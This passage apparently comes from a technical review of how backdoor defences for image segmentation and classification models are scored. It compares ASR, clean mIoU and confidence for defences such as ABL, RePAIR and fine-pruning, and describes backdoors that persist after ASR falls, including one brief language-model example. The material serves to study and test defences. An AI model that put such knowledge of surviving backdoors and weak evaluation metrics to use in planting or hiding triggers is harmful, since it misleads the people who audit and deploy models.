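| Model and defence | ASR, average | mIoU-A | mIoU-B |
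|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer, no defence | 69.1% | 71.95 | 75.80 |
| SegFormer, ABL | 23.9% | 20.87 | 22.50 |
| SegFormer, RePAIR | 0.1% | 74.52 | 72.30 |
| DeepLabV3+, no defence | 89.9% | 71.14 | 73.28 |
| DeepLabV3+, ABL | 58.3% | 36.66 | 40.97 |
| DeepLabV3+, RePAIR | 2.1% | 73.83 | 74.50 |

ABL, a defence that here trains the model to unlearn suspected poisoned images, cut the average ASR on SegFormer by about two-thirds, but it also cut mIoU on clean images from 75.80 to 22.50. Against one attack, it reduced ASR from 89.15% to 0.71%, so it would look like an excellent defence if ASR were the only score.

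Damage alone can lower ASR, since a ruined model that labels the whole street as sky has an ASR of 0%. But damage doesn't always remove the backdoor. On DeepLabV3+, ABL lowered mIoU on clean images by about 32 points on average, yet the car-to-person attack still had an ASR of 90.36%. Some of this damage may come from *RePAIR*'s settings for ABL, which included no recovery training after the unlearning step.

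The three scores still don't show whether the defence restores the cars' correct labels. If a defended model labels every car as building instead of road, ASR is 0%, and mIoU-A doesn't change because it leaves out the car pixels. *RePAIR* describes its high mIoU-A as recovery of the attacked classes, but mIoU-A as the paper defines it can't measure that. The defence is designed to move pixels back to their original class, so it probably restores many cars. The share of victim pixels with the correct label after the defence would measure this recovery.

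Averages over attacks can also hide a backdoor that was poor before any defence was applied. One of the eight attacks left SegFormer with an mIoU of 48.28 on clean images, compared with 80.46 for a clean model, so a buyer would probably have rejected the backdoored model even without a defence.

A defence test is informative only if the attack worked beforehand. On ADE20K, *RePAIR* measured ASRs of only 2.38% to 4.93%, before any defence, for attacks meant to make models label cars as road. It did not test its defence there, because lowering such a low rate would not show that a backdoor had been removed. Without the rate for a clean model, it is unclear whether the backdoors caused even these few percent.

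*RePAIR* did not apply this standard consistently. On PASCAL VOC, it reports that the defence lowered the ASR of one attack on SegFormer from 4.83% to 0.12%, although the starting rate was no higher than some it considered too low on ADE20K. Another VOC result, a fall from 98.42% to 0.50%, is much stronger evidence. But for VOC, *RePAIR* gives mIoU only after the defence, so readers can't tell how much the repair reduced it.

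Classifiers have the same problem. Abad and colleagues tested defences on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and only one brought ASR close to zero while keeping clean accuracy high. The others either left the backdoor working or badly reduced the model's clean accuracy. They also recommend running each defence on a model with no backdoor, to separate the defence's harm from the attack's. Most of the papers they reviewed don't discuss this.

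### Backdoors that remain after ASR falls

A low ASR after a defence means one version of the trigger no longer produces one result. The model may still respond to a stronger trigger, or to one in a different place. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) proposes a "backdoor existence coefficient", which measures how closely a defended model resembles the trojaned one internally. The paper reports that the coefficient stayed high after various defences even though ASR was low.

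*RePAIR* leaves the trojaned model's weights unchanged and corrects the predictions as the model runs. An ASR near zero shows that the correction works on the tested triggers, but anyone who copied the model without the correction would still get the whole backdoor.

The definition of success can also make a backdoor seem removed when it is not. If a backdoor makes a language model give one fixed refusal and ASR counts only exact matches, a slightly reworded refusal lowers the ASR even though the model still refuses.

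### Reporting several scores together

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built *TrojanZoo*, an early platform for testing backdoors in image classifiers under common conditions. They argued that ASR and the drop in clean accuracy were not enough to describe an attack. By 2022 the platform included eight attacks, 14 defences, six measures of attack performance and ten of defence performance.

One additional measure is the average confidence the model gives the target label when an attack succeeds. On a ten-class set of ImageNet photographs, two attacks had ASRs of 100% and 98.4%, but their average confidences were 0.50 and 1.0. An application that ignored uncertain predictions might block most of the first attack's successes but few of the second's.

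The platform's results also show how much a ranking depends on the test:

| Attack | ASR | ASR after retraining the whole model | ASR after moving to another dataset | Triggered images caught by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 30.4% | 77.0% | 7% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 27.1% | 26.9% | 13% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 95.3% | 10.0% | 91% |
| IMC | 100.0% | 88.7% | 14.3% | 99% |

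Latent Backdoor and IMC have the highest ASRs and survive retraining best. They nearly vanish when someone reuses the model on a different dataset, where guessing would give 10%. STRIP, a detector that blends each input with other images, also catches almost all of their triggers. BadNets has the lowest ASR but does best in the last two columns. The comparison is imperfect because the results in the first two columns were measured with a faint trigger and those in the last two with an opaque one.

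Pang and colleagues found a similar trade-off among defences. Adversarial retraining, which trains a model to resist small input changes, cut ASR by at least 83 points for every attack but lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 11 points. Fine-pruning, which removes rarely used neurons and then retrains the model, lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point but left Latent Backdoor and IMC with ASRs above 70%.

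Two of the platform's measures use IoU, which it calls Jaccard. One compares the neurons that respond most to clean inputs with those that respond most to triggered ones. The other compares the pixels of the real trigger with those of a trigger that a defender has reconstructed from the model. Either could reasonably be called a perturbation-based IoU, but neither compares outputs. The second measures how closely the defender reconstructed the trigger, which can differ from how well the defender detected the backdoor. For TrojanNN, the ABS method gave a stronger warning than Neural Cleanse, but its reconstructed trigger had a lower IoU with the real one (0.55 against 0.70).

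No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to offer the same range of scores for dense prediction. Zhang and colleagues come closest for segmentation. They measure ASR, PBA, CBA and all three kinds of trigger visibility, and they test six defences. *RePAIR* compares five defences, including its own, under the same conditions, but doesn't measure trigger visibility. Neither paper reports a false trigger rate or covers depth maps or restored images. Abad and colleagues' large comparison of defences tests only classifiers.
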